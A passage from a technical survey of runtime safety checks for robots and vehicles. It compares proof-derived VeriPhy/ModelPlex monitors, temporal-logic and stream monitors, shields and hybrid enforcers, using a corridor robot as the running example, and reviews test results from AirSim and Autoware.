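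In end-to-end learning, a single network turns images directly into commands without producing a distance estimate, so the monitor has no values to put into its formula. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes a research agenda for this case, including safety specifications for particular vision tasks and programs that adjust the modeling assumptions while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses exploration in the same setting and groups Fulton and Platzer's 2018 algorithm with other methods that optimize a reward under formal constraints.

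The multi-model method handles uncertainty about what an object is. If a vision network cannot tell whether an object is a parked cart or a pedestrian, the program can keep a model for each possibility and accept only actions that are safe under both. Fulton and Platzer give the example of an obstacle that may stand still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side. The model monitors still need correct positions to rule out any of the possibilities.

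The most reliable solution for now is to keep the vision network out of the monitor. The controller may use the camera, while the monitor reads the laser sensor, whose error has a known bound. This one simple sensor is enough for the corridor robot because its monitor needs only distance and elapsed time. A car that has to recognize pedestrians at 50 m/s has no such sensor, so its safety proof depends on an unverified vision network.

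## Testing the checks on robots and vehicles

Only tests can show whether a real machine meets the proofs' assumptions and how often the checks interfere with ordinary driving. VeriPhy's compiled checks have run on a small ground robot and, according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, in the driving simulator AirSim. Tests of related checks on a water tank, on rules for self-driving cars and on Autoware were all in simulation.

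### The corridor robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran VeriPhy's sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a commercial robot kit with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started at rest 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. They tested two untrusted controllers. Controller A keeps the chosen speed while that is safe and then stops. Controller B drives at the chosen speed but jumps to top speed near the obstacle, which is unsafe.

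Controller A caused no violations. With controller B, the controller monitor rejected the command about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 cm away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle moved closer, the robot stopped before reaching it.

In a simulation of the same robot, a faulty controller continually commanded full speed, starting from a distance of 50 cm. The robot moved 5 cm per cycle, and the check accepted about nine of these commands. The fallback took over just before the distance fell below the threshold εV. This is correct behavior, because full speed at 50 cm is safe even when a faulty controller commands it.

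These runs show that the compiled program works with real drivers and a slow sensor, and that it lets the robot drive close to an obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the monitors "do not raise excessive false alarms", but they report neither the number of runs nor an alarm rate, so the runs give little evidence of how often the checks fail. They also generated sandboxes for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but they tested only the corridor robot on hardware.

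### Why the fallback engaged at 4.6 cm

The controller monitor forbids driving below 5.5 cm, yet the fallback engaged at 4.6 cm. The reason is that the program checks the distance only once per cycle. With cycles of 200 ms at 25 cm/s, the last readings before the stop would have been:

| Reading (cm) | At least 5.5 cm? | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | yes | 25 cm/s |
| 9.6 | yes | 25 cm/s |
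| 4.6 | no | stop |

At 9.6 cm the model permits another full cycle at top speed. The first reading below the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 5.5 cm, depending on where the robot is when it measures. For example, after a reading of 5.6 cm, the next would be 0.6 cm.

The real robot needed about 2 cm to stop, so at 0.6 cm it could no longer stop in time. The program therefore uses a sensed distance with the 2.5 cm stopping margin already subtracted. The paper does not specify whether 4.6 cm is the distance before or after this correction, but the explanation is the same either way. If 4.6 cm is the real distance, the program's corrected distance was 2.1 cm, and one cycle earlier it was 7.1 cm, which is also above the threshold.

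The final gap of 2.6 cm is thus one of many possible gaps, which span several centimeters. To find the smallest, a tester would have to vary the starting distance in small steps over the 5.5 cm that the robot can cover in one cycle.

### Faults that a check detects too late

Bohrer and colleagues also simulated a hostile obstacle that moves toward the robot. The plant monitor detected the violation, but their descriptions of the outcome conflict. They label such runs as collisions caused by the environment in the plot's caption, but write in the text that the fallback "ensured safety in simulation".

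The caption fits the design of the check better, because the plant monitor requires only d⁺ ≥ 0 for a stopped robot. An obstacle that keeps approaching therefore triggers an alarm only once it has reached the robot.

In the water tank simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow in the third cycle, before it could take effect. The control software had computed this inflow from the initial water level, so it became unsafe as the tank filled. The model monitor detected the unmodeled extra inflow 2 seconds after it began. This was the longest possible delay, because the disturbance started exactly at the beginning of a cycle.

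Readers cannot reproduce the unsafe command from the published numbers. The article gives an inflow of 5/2, but the envelope never allows more than 1/2 with a maximum level of 1 and a cycle of 2 seconds. An inflow of 5/2 would have failed in the first cycle instead of the third.

Apart from the injected disturbance, the simulated tank followed the same equation as the model. The simulation therefore shows what each check can detect, but it could not have produced a realistic false alarm.

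### False alarms in a driving simulator

Bohrer and colleagues used the AirSim simulator to test the waypoint-following car from *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*. Their model describes driving along ideal lines and arcs, with a tolerance r of 1 m around each waypoint. AirSim's physics differ from this model, so false alarms are possible.

They compared a bang-bang controller, which switches between hard left and hard right, with three versions of a PD controller, which steers more strongly the farther the car is from its path. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The controller monitor seldom failed, with rates between 0.1% and 4.7%. The plant monitor failed much more often:

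| Track | Bang-bang | PD, slowest | PD, fastest | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, about 29 m/s | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues recorded no safety violations, meaning that the car met its speed limits at the waypoints, so in that sense all of these alarms were false. But they correctly indicated that the car had left the range of motions for which the proof holds. The researchers attribute this to AirSim's physics being more complicated than ideal arcs, the controllers straying from the path at high speed, and the bang-bang controller's rough steering.

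They conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on all tracks, but this holds only for the first two. On the third, the best automatic controller violated the plant monitor 66% of the time, so the formal guarantee did not apply for most of that drive.

The fallback is supposed to brake the car at its maximum rate after a plant violation. If the car had braked that hard 66% of the time on the third track, it would have had to accelerate almost twice as hard the rest of the time to keep its average speed of 29.5 m/s. Cars usually brake harder than they accelerate, so the braking must have been weaker or less frequent than the failure rate suggests. The paper does not report how long each intervention lasted.

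A larger r would cause fewer alarms, and the proof would still hold because it covers every positive r. But the car could then stray farther from its path, so whoever plans the waypoints would need more free space around them.

### Tests on code compiled from the model

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that the company Mobileye uses as the basis for its self-driving car. One rule sets the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. It assumes that the rear car accelerates at its maximum for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. *Slow Down, Move Over* proves that the rules prevent collisions in one lane, whether the cars follow each other or drive toward each other. It also proves that any shorter distance would allow a collision.

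For testing, the study translates the model into Python code. A programmer first replaces the model's free choices with fixed ones, such as maximum acceleration whenever the distance permits it, and proves that the result stays within the envelope. A theorem about the translation guarantees that, rounding aside, the model can reach every state the Python program reaches. A collision in the Python simulation is therefore also a collision in the model.

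In the first test, the rear car had a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too many. The ModelPlex monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented a collision. The alarm did not trigger a fallback, and the rear car ran into the front car. The failed part of the monitor also showed which control decision was wrong, since each part corresponds to one path through the model.

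The study also explains how to recognize a faulty model. If a simulated drive ends in a collision before any monitor raises an alarm, the model permits the collision.

A third test compared two values of the reaction time ρ for cars that drive toward each other. The cars stopped much closer together with ρ = 1 s than with ρ = 6 s. For two cars at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², the rule's formula requires a distance of 58 m with ρ = 1 s and 313 m with ρ = 6 s. Both values are safe in the model, but a car that needs 313 m would rarely get past another one on a narrow road.

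The simulated cars follow the model's equations, so these tests can reveal faults in a controller or a model, but not differences between the model and real traffic. The study reports no alarm rates.

### Checking the Autoware controller

Ishii applied the waypoint model to the controller in Autoware, a full set of driving software. He re-proved in KeYmaera X that the car stays within a band around the arc to its target waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever the car is within distance r of the waypoint. He also repeated the liveness proof, which shows that the car can reach the waypoint.

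Ishii hand-wrote the checks that compare Autoware with the model and ran them on recorded drives, so they could not override anything. The checks test the starting state, the car's position relative to the band, and the commanded acceleration. They do not include a plant monitor, so they detect unexpected motion only when it takes the car out of the band or makes the target speed unreachable.

He generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran them in two simulators. One is a simple simulator that comes with Autoware, and the other, AWSIM, uses a physics engine. A script cut the recordings into windows, each of which follows the car from a starting point to its next target. There were about 2,700 windows from the simple simulator and about 2,000 from AWSIM. With a position tolerance of 0.2 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, the results were:

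| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| No alarm, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| No alarm, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Alarm, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Alarm, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Most alarms were justified. In the simple simulator, 84% of the windows with an alarm missed the target, and only 1.3% of the windows that reached it had an alarm. In AWSIM, these figures were 90% and 1.5%.

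The third row was zero for all 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried, and he concludes that passing the checks reliably indicates that the car will reach its target. This is useful evidence because the proofs show only that the car can reach the target, not that it will. But the script had already removed windows that did not cover the whole way to the target, and these might have included some in which the car passed every check and stopped short.

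Loosening the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s reduced alarms in the simple simulator only slightly, from 6.8% to 6.0% of all windows. But only 25% of alarms now came with a missed target, because many windows that had missed the narrow speed range counted as successes under the wider one. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined.

The recordings revealed several differences between Autoware and the model:

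- The controller is supposed to limit its acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the recordings contain values of up to 2.5.
- With small tolerances, the car left the band around its path or could no longer reach the target speed in time.
- Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Failures were more common in sharp curves, and Ishii could not determine the exact cause.

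Ishii excluded the failed tasks from the analysis and argues that this does not affect his conclusions. The exclusion does limit them, because a monitor would matter most in these drives. An earlier version of the study counted 41 of the AWSIM tasks as failures, presumably because of a fault in the batch program that ran them. He reran these tasks and corrected the numbers.

He set both acceleration limits in the model to 1.5 m/s² so that most of the acceleration outliers would pass. But the model also uses the braking limit to calculate the distance the car needs to slow down, so the check assumes stronger braking than the controller is supposed to command. Slowing from 10 to 5 m/s takes 25 m at 1.5 m/s² but 37.5 m at 1 m/s². *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* avoids this problem by using separate constants for the strongest braking the car may apply and the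 braking it can always deliver.

### A test procedure

None of these studies measures everything an engineer would want to know before relying on the checks, but together they suggest a procedure:

1. Measure the longest cycle, the weakest braking and the largest sensor error on the real machine, and set the model's constants accordingly.
2. Drive normally with a trusted controller while the monitors only record their results. Use new drives for this, since the constants already fit the old ones.
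3. Turn the fallback on and inject faults into the controller, such as constant full speed, a sudden jump in speed near an obstacle, or a clock that it fails to reset.
4. Inject faults into the surroundings, such as a moving obstacle, a delayed cycle, a slippery floor or a sensor that repeats its last reading. Record separately whether a check detected the fault and whether the machine stayed safe.

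In the second step, alarms per hour are more informative than percentages. The corridor robot runs about 18,000 cycles per hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% means 18 alarms per hour. VeriPhy's program leaves its loop at the first plant violation. At this rate, that would happen after 200 seconds on average. If alarms occur independently, an engineer needs about three hours of driving without an alarm to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour.

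The override rate, the share of commands that the sandbox replaces, also belongs in this step. With a trusted controller, it measures the performance lost to the checks. Recording a second, more permissive check alongside the first shows how much of this loss is avoidable. For the corridor robot, the second check would be the wider envelope with the test d ≥ εv. Every command that passes this check but fails the original one leads to an unnecessary stop.

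Tests should keep injecting faults after the robot has stopped, because a test that ends at the first stop would miss later collisions caused by sensor errors. The GoPiGo3's laser detects an obstacle only about 94% of the time. Suppose the robot is standing 2.6 cm from the wall, the faulty controller keeps proposing full speed, and each missed detection produces a long distance reading. The controller monitor would then accept full speed in 6% of cycles, and one such cycle is enough to hit the wall. If the misses are independent, the chance of a collision within ten cycles, or two seconds, is 46%.

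### Telling a wrong model from a wrong controller

When something goes wrong, the combination of results shows where to look first:

| Controller monitor | Plant monitor | What happens | Look first at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Accepts | The fallback takes over | The controller, or the envelope if a trusted controller causes the rejections |
| Accepts | Rejects | The program leaves its loop | The physics, the clock and the sensors |
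| Accepts | Accepts | A collision | The model, the plant monitor's tolerance and the sensor readings |

Under the rule from *Slow Down, Move Over*, the last case counts as a fault in the model. This conclusion is correct in a simulation that follows the model's equations exactly. On a real robot, however, VeriPhy's plant monitor can accept an approaching obstacle until contact, even though the model's safety proof is correct.

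Engineers can tell these cases apart by replaying the recorded commands in a simulation compiled from the model. If the collision also happens in the simulation, the model permits it, and either the safety proof is missing or the proved condition was wrong. If it does not, the real motion or the sensor readings differed from the model, and the plant monitor was too loose to detect the difference.

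When a monitor raises frequent alarms without a collision, testing several controllers on several tracks helps find the cause. Bohrer and colleagues did this in AirSim. On the track with medium turns, the bang-bang controller violated the plant monitor more than four times as often as the slowest PD controller. The track and physics were the same, so the difference came from the controller. On the fast track, every automatic controller that finished had a failure rate of 66%, while human drivers had a rate of 48%. Tuning the PD controller did not change its rate on that track, which suggests that the model or its 1 m tolerance caused the failures.

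## Choosing between proof-derived checks, temporal-logic monitors and shields

ModelPlex and VeriPhy need a model and a safety proof, and for many machines nobody has either. Engineers can instead write a requirement as a formula and monitor it directly, or have a program use simulations to determine which actions are safe. The corridor robot example shows when each of these methods reacts and what it assumes.

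### Monitoring a formula over time

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measured values change over time. Its formulas join comparisons such as d ≥ 0 using "and", "or", "not" and operators with time limits in seconds. The formula □[0,60] P means that P holds at every moment of the next 60 seconds, and ◊[0,5] P means that P holds at some moment in the next five.

A monitor can also compute a formula's robustness, the margin by which it holds. The robustness of the formula d ≥ 0 is d. "And" and □ take the smallest of the values they combine, while "or" and ◊ take the largest. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), positive robustness means that the formula holds, negative robustness means that it is violated, and 0 is inconclusive.

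For the corridor robot, the formula □[0,60](d ≥ 0) takes one line and needs no model. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *mstlo*, a software library for monitoring STL, offer several ways to evaluate such a formula during a run. The monitor can wait until the 60 seconds are over. It can report a violation as soon as one occurs. Or it can maintain an interval that contains every robustness value still possible. The table shows this interval when an obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s and the robot drives toward it at full speed:

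| Time (ms) | d (µm) | Possible robustness (µm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | up to 300,000 | open |
| 220 | 223,000 | up to 223,000 | open |
| 440 | 146,000 | up to 146,000 | open |
| 660 | 69,000 | up to 69,000 | open |
| 880 | −8,000 | up to −8,000 | violated |

The monitor gives its verdict after the collision. The margin shrinks beforehand, which hints at the danger, but nothing in the monitor implies that it will keep shrinking. Raising the limit from 0 to 77,000 µm would have triggered an alarm at 69,000 µm, but that limit comes from a model in which the robot and obstacle close the gap at 350 mm/s for up to 220 ms.

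An STL monitor that predicts future states therefore also needs a model. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (2025) takes this approach for formulas with nested time operators. For the robot, the predicted condition would be d ≥ (v + 100)·ε, the same formula as in ModelPlex's prediction monitor. STL can express this condition, but the proof that checking it before each decision protects the next cycle comes from dL.

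When copying a proved condition into STL, it also matters when the monitor evaluates it. The rule "whenever the robot drives, d ≥ 55,000" is correct at the moment of decision. A monitor that evaluates the rule continuously raises false alarms in ordinary driving, because a robot that starts a cycle at 60,000 µm is allowed to be at 10,000 µm by the end.

STL is most useful for requirements about timing and order. Thomsen and colleagues monitor a simulated incubator that must bring its temperature back into range within 360 seconds whenever it drops too low. When they simulated an open lid, the monitor detected the violation, and its estimated memory use stayed bounded. A loop invariant cannot directly state such a deadline. However, the monitor can detect a missed deadline only after the 360 seconds have passed.

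A monitor can detect that an "always" property has been violated, but it can never confirm that the property holds. With an infinite time limit, a monitor that waits for the full period never gives a verdict, so Thomsen and colleagues support only finite limits and recommend a sufficiently large one.

Their measurements on a laptop with an Apple M4 Pro processor show what the different evaluations cost per sample:

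| Formula | Verdict or robustness value (µs) | Robustness interval (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, no time operator | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Response within 100 s, over 1,000 s | 0.27–0.29 | 469 |
| "Until" over 1,000 s | 1.1–4.4 | 2,730 |

Samples arrived once per simulated second. Even 2.7 ms would be a small part of the corridor robot's 200 ms cycle, but a machine that samples a thousand times per second could not compute the interval for the last formula between samples. In its discrete-time mode, the older Python library RTAMT took 3 to 218 µs to compute robustness values for the same three formulas.

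### Streams with a fixed memory budget

Another kind of monitor treats sensor values as streams and computes new streams from them. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes this approach using the specification language RTLola, with aircraft as the main example. Simple conditions test single readings, such as whether the altitude is negative. Others compare two sensors, such as a sonic altimeter and an air-pressure sensor that both give an altitude. A specification can also count how often an aircraft strays from the direct path between waypoints during a flight and raise an error if the count exceeds ten.

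For the robot, a useful stream condition detects a distance sensor that keeps repeating its last reading. In simplified notation:

```
input  distance, speed
output frozen  :=  speed > 0
                   ∧  distance = distance one reading ago
                   ∧  distance = distance two readings ago
trigger frozen "Distance sensor repeats its reading"
```

The trigger catches a frozen sensor, a fault that neither of VeriPhy's checks catches. If the sensor freezes at 30 cm while the robot drives at full speed with 200 ms cycles, the trigger fires after 400 ms, when the wall is still 20 cm away. A working sensor cannot cause a false alarm at this speed in front of a stationary wall, because the distance shrinks by 10 cm over two cycles and two sensor errors of 3 cm can hide at most 6 cm of that.

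RTLola calculates how much memory a monitor needs before the monitor runs. Here the monitor has to store two earlier distances of 32 bits each, or eight bytes in total. To make this calculation possible, the language excludes conditions whose memory use depends on the input. Schwenger's example is the requirement that every request be granted within one second. A monitor would have to store the arrival time of each open request, and there is no limit on how many requests can be open.

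RTLola accepts approximations that use constant memory, but they can miss violations. Suppose a barometer must deliver 9 to 11 readings per second, and the monitor counts them once per second. If four consecutive half-seconds contain 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings, both counts are 10, but the middle two half-seconds together contain 14 readings.

RTLola's fixed memory budget is a strong argument for using it on an embedded computer. VeriPhy's theorem gives no guarantee if the program runs out of memory, which an RTLola monitor cannot do. RTLola's interpreter processes an event in 1.5 µs, and a compiler can turn the specification into software or a hardware circuit. The compiler can also add annotations that let other tools verify the generated code.

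Schwenger wants engineers to plan the monitor together with the vehicle. The monitor reads data without disturbing operation, and only an alarm affects the controller. For example, an alarm can switch the system to a simpler verified controller that shuts it down, as in Simplex. Before deployment, engineers mark where they expect alarms in recorded drives or flights and compare these moments with the monitor's output. This finds mistakes in the specification only if the recordings contain the relevant situations. After a mission, the monitor's output helps investigators because it keeps safety data that the regular log may have dropped.

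### Filling the gaps between samples

Logs are often incomplete, and neither an STL formula nor a stream condition determines what happened between two entries. Ghosh and André (2024), in *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, fill these gaps with a bounding model, which must allow at least every motion the real system can make. The model can be crude, and knowing a car's maximum speed or acceleration is often enough.

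For the corridor robot, let the bounding model state that the distance changes by at most 350 mm/s in either direction. Suppose the log contains a distance of 300,000 µm and then nothing for five cycles of 220 ms. The offline analysis has two steps:

1. Compute which distances are possible after each cycle. After four cycles the lower limit is −8,000 µm, so a collision is possible.
2. Check whether the next log entry is reachable from the collision. In the one remaining cycle, the distance can grow by at most 77,000 µm.

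If the next entry is 240,000 µm, no collision can have happened at any skipped cycle. If it is 40,000 µm, the method reports "potentially unsafe", although the robot may just have driven toward the wall at 236 mm/s. The method never misses a violation at the discrete time steps it examines, but it can raise false alarms.

A running monitor can use the same calculation to determine when it next has to measure. Starting at 300,000 µm, the robot could skip three measurements and take one after the fourth cycle, when the distance might first be negative. This saves energy and is enough for the monitor Ghosh and André assume, which only observes. A monitor that has to trigger the brakes must measure earlier to stop the robot in time.

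In a simulation of adaptive cruise control with three state variables, the running version needed only 50 samples over 2,000 time steps to establish that the run was safe. The computation took 124 seconds on a laptop, or about 62 ms per step. In a model of automated anesthesia, the running version took 84 samples and correctly classified the run as safe. The offline version received a log with 115 samples and wrongly classified the same run as unsafe, so the timing of the samples mattered more than their number.

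These experiments cannot show what happens when the bounding model is wrong, because Ghosh and André generated the logs from that model. They say the main difference from ModelPlex is that their method assumes the system complies with its model, while ModelPlex checks this at runtime. For the robot, an obstacle moving at 500 mm/s would invalidate every verdict without causing an alarm. However, a bound of 350 mm/s is easier to defend than the exact equation d′ = −v, and the method can also handle uncertain timestamps.

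### Computing a shield

A shield is a table or rule that gives the permitted actions for each state. It has the same job as dL's control envelope, but a program computes it from a model without anyone having to find a loop invariant. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Divide the state space into rectangular cells.
2. For every cell and action, find the cells in which the system may be at its next decision.
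3. Start with all cells that satisfy the safety condition, and remove every cell in which each action may lead outside the remaining ones. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining cell, permit the actions that can lead only to remaining cells.

This amounts to a game in which the controller picks an action and its opponent picks one of the cells that action can lead to. A cell remains only if the controller can stay safe forever from it, whatever the opponent picks.

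Suppose the robot can stop or drive at 100 or 250 mm/s, with cycles of 220 ms and cells of 20,000 µm. At 100 mm/s it moves 22,000 µm per cycle, and at 250 mm/s it moves 55,000 µm. The resulting shield is:

| Cell (µm) | Stop | 100 mm/s | 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
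| 60,000 and above | permitted | permitted | permitted |

At 50,000 µm the shield lets the robot drive slowly, while the original dL envelope forces a stop. The program computed this more permissive rule without being given it. The cells also make the shield too strict in places. At 30,000 µm the robot could safely drive at 100 mm/s, but the shield forbids it because a robot at 20,000 µm, in the same cell, would hit the wall at that speed.

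A stopped robot is always safe here, so step 3 removes nothing. Without the stop action, step 3 removes the two cells nearest the wall in the first round, the next two in the second, and eventually all of them. The algorithm therefore correctly finds that no shield exists for a robot that must keep driving forward.

Smaller cells make the shield more precise, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, one variable needs 100 cells and five need ten billion. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) notes that refining the grid soon becomes infeasible, and changes the coordinates before dividing the state space. For a braking car, one could replace the current distance with the distance that would remain after a full stop. The border between safe and unsafe states is then a straight line that fits the grid.

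The case for shields is strongest where a dL proof would be hard. Brorholt and colleagues use the example of a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. The player can hit the ball only when it is at least four meters high, and it loses a random amount of speed at each bounce. Their tool accepts such models, including ones with nonlinear equations, random events and calls to C code. It also compresses the finished table into a decision tree and can train a learning controller that chooses only among the permitted actions. In the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), controllers trained under the shield performed better than those that received it only after training.

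### Where a shield's guarantee is lost

If step 2 finds every possible transition, a shield gives a guarantee for unlimited time, as a dL proof does. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the grid is then also a shield for the original model. But step 2 cannot be exact for such general models, because which states they can reach is undecidable. The tool therefore simulates the model from a few starting points in each cell and records where each run ends.

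This can miss dangerous transitions. Suppose that in 1% of cycles the robot's obstacle jumps 10,000 µm closer. In the cell from 60,000 to 80,000 µm, driving at full speed is then dangerous below 65,000 µm. With four evenly spaced starting points, only the one at 60,000 µm can reveal the danger. One simulation per point has a 99% chance of missing it, and 100 simulations per point have a 37% chance. If the simulations miss it, the shield permits full speed in the whole cell.

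Brorholt and colleagues recommend testing the finished shield with statistical methods, and in the 2023 paper they concede that with sampling "hard safety guarantees are out of reach". A thousand simulated runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3% per run. That may be enough for a toy ball or a warehouse cart, but a train control system needs a far lower rate.

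The guarantee also fails if the user leaves out a variable that matters. To reduce the number of cells, the tool lets users omit variables from the grid, and it starts every simulation with the omitted variables at their initial values. For example, if the model treats the obstacle's speed as constant and the user omits it with an initial value of 0, the obstacle is stationary in every simulation, and the shield permits full speed toward a moving obstacle.

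Finally, the model may not fit the real machine. This is a problem for both shields and dL proofs, but ModelPlex adds a check on the physics, whereas a shield only lists actions for each state. A shield is also computed for specific parameter values. If the robot's longest cycle is 260 ms instead of 220 ms, the shield has to be recomputed, while the dL proof still applies with the new value of ε.

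### Correcting commands between control cycles

Shields and VeriPhy's sandbox act only when the controller makes a decision. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, June 2026) presents an enforcer that can also act between decisions.

The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a diagram of the system's operating modes. Each mode has differential equations and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Conditions on the arrows between modes determine when the system may switch. The enforcer starts the automaton in the observed state, calculates how the state will evolve, and checks the controller's commands against the automaton. It can suppress or delay a command, or insert one of its own.

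Their example is a car that must stay more than 10 m behind another car, which drives at a constant 50 km/h. The controller is faulty and accelerates too often. Without the enforcer, the distance eventually falls below 10 m. With it, the run includes these corrections:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Controller | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | – | carries it out |
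| 5.22 | 100.0 | – | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | – | inserts "decelerate" |

The enforcer applies every rule in the automaton, including rules that the safety distance does not require. At 1.00 s the car is slower than the one ahead, and under the paper's speed-distance curve it could drive at its top speed of 120 km/h. The enforcer still delays acceleration until the distance reaches 100 m, because the automaton does not permit it earlier.

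An enforcer that can insert a stop between decisions would help the corridor robot when a cycle takes too long. In a 300 ms cycle that starts at 60,000 µm at full speed, VeriPhy's robot hits the wall after 240 ms. An enforcer whose driving mode has the invariant d ≥ 5,000 would insert a stop after 220 ms, provided it runs on a separate timer. If the obstacle also approaches at 100 mm/s, contact comes after 171 ms, before the inserted stop. The enforcer calculates the distance between decisions from its equations, and its algorithm does not test these equations against later measurements.

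Sarwar and colleagues also give a condition for a property to be enforceable. From every permitted state, some action must lead to a permitted state. As printed, this condition is too weak, because every mode has a "stutter" action that is always available and changes nothing. A real robot that is 1 mm from the wall at full speed and needs 2 cm to stop would satisfy the condition, although it would hit the wall 4 ms later whatever action it took. Whoever writes the automaton has to exclude such states through the invariants, whereas in dL the step condition of the safety proof forces the modeler to exclude them.

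The paper gives a short inductive proof sketch for the algorithm. The method applies only to classes of automata for which the necessary calculations are solvable. In the simulated example, with three variables and one decision per second, the enforcer took an average of 4.67 ms per event. Hardware tests are left to future work.

### The same faults under four methods

The table compares how four methods respond to faults in the corridor robot. The STL formula is □[0,60](d ≥ 0), and the shield is the one computed above. The enforcer's automaton permits full speed only when d ≥ 55,000 µm and has the invariant d ≥ 5,000 µm while driving.

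| Fault | VeriPhy's checks | STL monitor | Shield | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software commands full speed at 50,000 µm | stop before the robot moves | alarm after contact | forbids the command | suppresses the command |
| Cycle of 300 ms, started at 60,000 µm at full speed | alarm after contact | alarm after contact | no reaction | inserts a stop after 220 ms |
| Obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s, cycle started at 69,000 µm | alarm after contact | alarm after contact | no reaction | inserts a stop after 256 ms, too late |
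| Sensor frozen at 300,000 µm | no reaction | no reaction | no reaction | no reaction |
| Software proposes only full speed at 54,000 µm | robot stays safe but never moves | no alarm | robot stays safe but never moves | robot stays safe but never moves |

VeriPhy's column looks weak in the second and third rows because its plant monitor is deliberately loose. ModelPlex's prediction monitor and exact model monitor can react earlier to the approaching obstacle. Shields and plain STL formulas have no counterpart to these two monitors.

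### Comparison on fixed criteria

The first table covers what each method needs and what it can do:

| Method | Input | Properties | Moment of warning | Corrects the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-derived checks | dL model and safety proof | safety conditions with a proof | before a bad command takes effect; after a measurement for the physics | yes, with a fallback |
| STL monitor | formula | timing, order, deadlines, margins | at the violation, or earlier with a predictive model | no |
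| Stream monitor | RTLola specification | limits, rates, sensor comparisons, counts | when a trigger condition becomes true | no, but an alarm can switch controllers |
| Bounding-model monitor | unsafe region and a bound on the motion | staying out of the region | at the next sample, or afterward from a log | no |
| Shield | model to simulate, grid, short list of actions | staying out of unsafe states | before the action | yes, by restricting actions |
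| Hybrid enforcer | hybrid automaton | permitted modes, their order and their invariants | before a predicted violation, even between decisions | yes, by suppressing, delaying or inserting commands |

The second covers the size of the examples, the overhead and the proofs. The dimension for proof-derived checks comes from the five case studies by Mitsch and Platzer and counts constants as well as variables, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

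| Method | State dimension | Runtime cost | Proof about the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-derived checks | 5 to 16, with constants | 28 ns for one distance check (Franchetti and colleagues) | formula proved in KeYmaera X, and VeriPhy extends the proof to machine code |
| STL monitor | no state model | 0.16 to 4.4 µs per sample, up to 2,730 µs with intervals | tests and benchmarks of the code |
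| Stream monitor | no state model | 1.5 µs per event in the interpreter | memory limit computed in advance, optional annotations for code verification |
| Bounding-model monitor | 3 to 4 | about 62 ms per time step | algorithm proved on paper for discrete time steps |
| Shield | 2 for the bouncing ball | one lookup in a table or tree | theorem for exact transitions, which sampling does not provide |
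| Hybrid enforcer | 3 | 4.67 ms per event | proof sketch for the algorithm |

The times come from different computers and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. A proof-derived check is fast because most of the work happens before the robot runs. The bounding-model monitor and the enforcer calculate possible motions during operation, which takes thousands of times longer but lets them handle situations for which nobody has prepared a formula.

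### Which methods to combine

For a safety condition with simple physics, such as the robot's distance to a wall, the proof-derived check is the best choice. The proof takes little effort and covers every value of the constants, which neither the shield nor the enforcer does. A shield is better if the machine has few variables and actions, its behavior is easy to simulate but hard to prove anything about, and statistical evidence of safety is acceptable. Temporal-logic monitors are the only option if the machine is a black box or if engineers may observe it but not intervene.

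The methods work well together when each does a different job. The last two rows of the fault table show what VeriPhy's robot lacks. The stream condition for a frozen sensor covers one of these gaps, and stream monitors in general can test some of the assumptions about sensors and timing that VeriPhy's theorem depends on.

An STL formula covers the other. Let r be 1 whenever the sandbox replaces a command and 0 otherwise. The formula

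```
□[0,600] ( r = 1  →  ◊[0,5] r = 0 )
```

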